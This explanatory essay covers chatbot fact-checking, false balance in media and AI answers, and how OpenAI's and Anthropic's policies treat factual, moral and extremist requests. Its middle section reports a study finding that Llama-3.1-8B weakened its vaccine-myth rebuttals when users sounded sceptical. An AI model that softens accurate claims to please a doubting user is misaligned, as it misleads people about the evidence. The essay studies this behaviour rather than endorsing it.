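Corrections from chatbots seem to persuade people of different politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested how Americans' trust in political headlines changed after they talked to chatbots with an assigned political leaning. The conversations reduced trust in false headlines among members of both parties, and it mattered little whether the chatbot seemed to share the participant's politics. But the researchers had carefully set up these chatbots to label headlines correctly, and they warn that general-purpose chatbots may be wrong more often.

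Correcting a claim may not undo its political effect. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) warns that false positions can sway an audience even when presented with a fact-check, and cites an experiment that Barrera and colleagues ran during France's 2017 presidential campaign. Participants who read misleading claims by Marine Le Pen about immigration became more likely to support her. Official figures corrected their factual beliefs but did not reverse the increase in support. This may be because the claims drew attention to immigration, and a correction does too.

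### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* traces it to well-meaning journalists who take a rule that is fair for matters of opinion and apply it to matters of fact. Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known count, examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation as causes.

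Experiments suggest that presenting a false claim alongside the true one misleads readers about what experts think. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read claims that vaccines cause autism, claims that they do not, both, or an unrelated article. People who read both were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. This belief appeared to explain their lower certainty.

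Even when people are told how many experts take each side, reading a comment from each side can make the two seem more equal. In Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), participants saw the number of experts who agreed or disagreed with various claims, including claims about economics. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split. An assistant that writes "nearly all researchers reject this" and then gives each side a paragraph could easily have the same effect.

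These readers saw news-style material, not a chatbot's answers, and their reactions don't show that balance is a mistake on questions of value. Stray and colleagues found that few readers complain about balance on such questions.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models shift to false balance when a user sounds sceptical. Three small open models gave a total of 135,000 responses to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The wording of the questions ranged from expressing no opinion to expressing strong doubt. A model grader found almost no false balance at any level of doubt, so Cheon also counted phrases that assert a scientific consensus, hedge, or present two sides.

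Strong doubt from the user made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B more assertive on climate change, with nearly three times as many consensus phrases. When the user was sceptical, the model's score for consensus phrases rose by 0.133 in its rebuttals of climate myths but fell by 0.050 in its rebuttals of vaccine myths. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did not weaken in this way on vaccines.

Counting phrases is a crude way to judge a rebuttal. An explanation of where mRNA goes in the cell may contain no consensus phrases and still be better than "scientists agree that this is false". The models were also far weaker than the leading ones, which may behave differently. Cheon did not ask the models to present the sceptics' case.

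Results differed in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama's overall assertiveness score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact became less assertive by 0.38 points and its rebuttals of myths more assertive by 0.50. A third model, Mistral-7B, had hardly reacted to a single sceptical question but became more assertive under sustained pressure. Cheon's conversation results rest on few questions, but they are a reason to test more than one reply.

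Users also build false claims into their questions, as in "Why did they approve a vaccine that changes your DNA?" An assistant that accepts this premise will explain why regulators approved such a vaccine, when they never did. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models with web search on questions about the day's news. The model best at detecting false premises caught 80% of them. Another caught only 59% but answered such questions most accurately, because it was better at finding the right information.

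### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sets different defaults for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should give context, including laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. More generally, OpenAI rejects "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective. The model may explain that a theory lacks evidence, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user.

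OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Spec on August 18 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Many questions mix facts and values. Whether hospitals should dismiss unvaccinated nurses, for example, depends partly on how well the vaccine prevents infection and partly on how to weigh patients' safety against nurses' freedom. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant would presumably answer the factual part as far as it can and stay neutral on the rest. An assistant that gave each side a paragraph would fail to do this if it let one side include the claim about DNA.

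The defaults don't apply when a user asks for one side. OpenAI wants its models to generally present perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum", and counts it as a violation if a model refuses to argue that Stalin was a good leader. In OpenAI's sample answer, the model offers aspects of Stalin's rule that "could be seen as effective, though not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense", and mentions the millions of deaths before industrialisation. Stalin's admirers would hardly recognise this as their case, since many of them deny or excuse the deaths. As with vaccines, the most defensible version supports a narrower conclusion, but here the reader can see that the conclusion has changed from "good" to "effective".

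OpenAI is stricter about helping violent movements. A model should not write a pamphlet to recruit young people to the terrorist group ISIS, even with a disclaimer, or list reasons for putting Christians in camps. Users and developers can change the default of objectivity, but nobody can override these prohibitions in a conversation. OpenAI probably treats the pamphlet differently from the Stalin essay because someone could use the pamphlet to recruit people.

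This rules out a faithful rendition written in the recruiter's own voice. The model can still help a teacher who wants to know why people joined. It may explain that such pamphlets promise belonging and tell a story of us against them, and it may quote propaganda if it identifies it as such and explains the harm. Such a description can still be faithful by Bensinger's standard. OpenAI also permits limited requests to summarise or translate sensitive text that the user supplies, provided the model adds no new forbidden content.

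Anthropic's rules on political even-handedness are less specific than OpenAI's, although its system prompts separately list things Claude must refuse, such as helping to make weapons. Under the even-handedness rules, Claude should give the best case for "most viewpoints", which implies unnamed exceptions, and offer several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Claude should also be accurate on every topic. On vaccines and DNA, the two companies' rules lead to much the same answer. They would differ more if moral opinion were different. In 1800, when slavery had many respectable defenders, a rule based on moral consensus would have called for several perspectives on it, while OpenAI's rule would have called for condemnation.

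### Who decides that a question is settled

Both companies' rules require someone to judge whether the evidence is strong enough or the consensus wide enough. The usual argument for relying on experts is that neither a reader nor an assistant can repeat the vaccine trials. Researchers can examine the data and have something to gain by proving one another wrong, so their agreement is good evidence. An assistant that didn't rely on experts might repeat whatever its training text contained most often. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream views dominate what is written about them online. The paper calls this lucky, and models might not do so on a subject that enthusiasts write about more than specialists do.

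People who distrust such lines can point to the pandemic. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted as a "fact" that Covid-19 was not airborne, and later acknowledged that it spreads through the air. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. An assistant that followed those lines would have confidently corrected people on open questions. Critics also object to the power involved. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* quotes a warning that whoever configures these models could "gain disproportionate influence over public discourse". If a developer wrongly treats a question as settled, the mistake may reappear in millions of private conversations, where competitors can't easily contradict it as they could a newspaper's.

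These examples are a strong reason not to treat any official statement as final, but only a weak reason to doubt consensus in general. Both concerned a new virus, and in each case the officials or the company claimed more than the evidence supported. They give no reason to doubt that mRNA vaccines don't alter DNA, which follows from much older knowledge of how cells work. An assistant can take the objection into account by stating who agrees with a judgment, on what evidence, and how recent that evidence is. Someone who distrusts health agencies can then look at the trials, and the answer won't depend on an agency's old statement if the evidence changes.

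Experts also have special authority only within their field. A cardiologist can say how often heart inflammation follows vaccination, but has no special authority on whether an employer should dismiss people who refuse a vaccine. Some distrust of experts probably comes from statements that present a policy judgment as a scientific finding, such as "the science says we must have mandates". An assistant should not correct an opponent of mandates by citing a consensus on vaccine safety.

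How an assistant should present a defense of a grave wrong depends partly on what the user asked. In 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun defended slavery as "a positive good" and claimed that enslaved people lived better than the poor of Europe. A history student who asks how Calhoun argued needs his case as he made it, along with a correction of his claim about enslaved people's lives. But if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, presenting Calhoun's speech alongside an abolitionist's would suggest that the question is still open.

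OpenAI's category of "fundamental human rights violations" is harder to apply to current disputes. Many opponents of abortion believe it violates a right to life, and many supporters of legal abortion believe a ban violates a woman's rights over her body. If a developer put abortion or a ban on it in the same category as slavery, the assistant would have to condemn a view that a large part of the public holds. The developer could avoid this by limiting the category to wrongs that hardly anyone still defends, but then the test would again be moral consensus.
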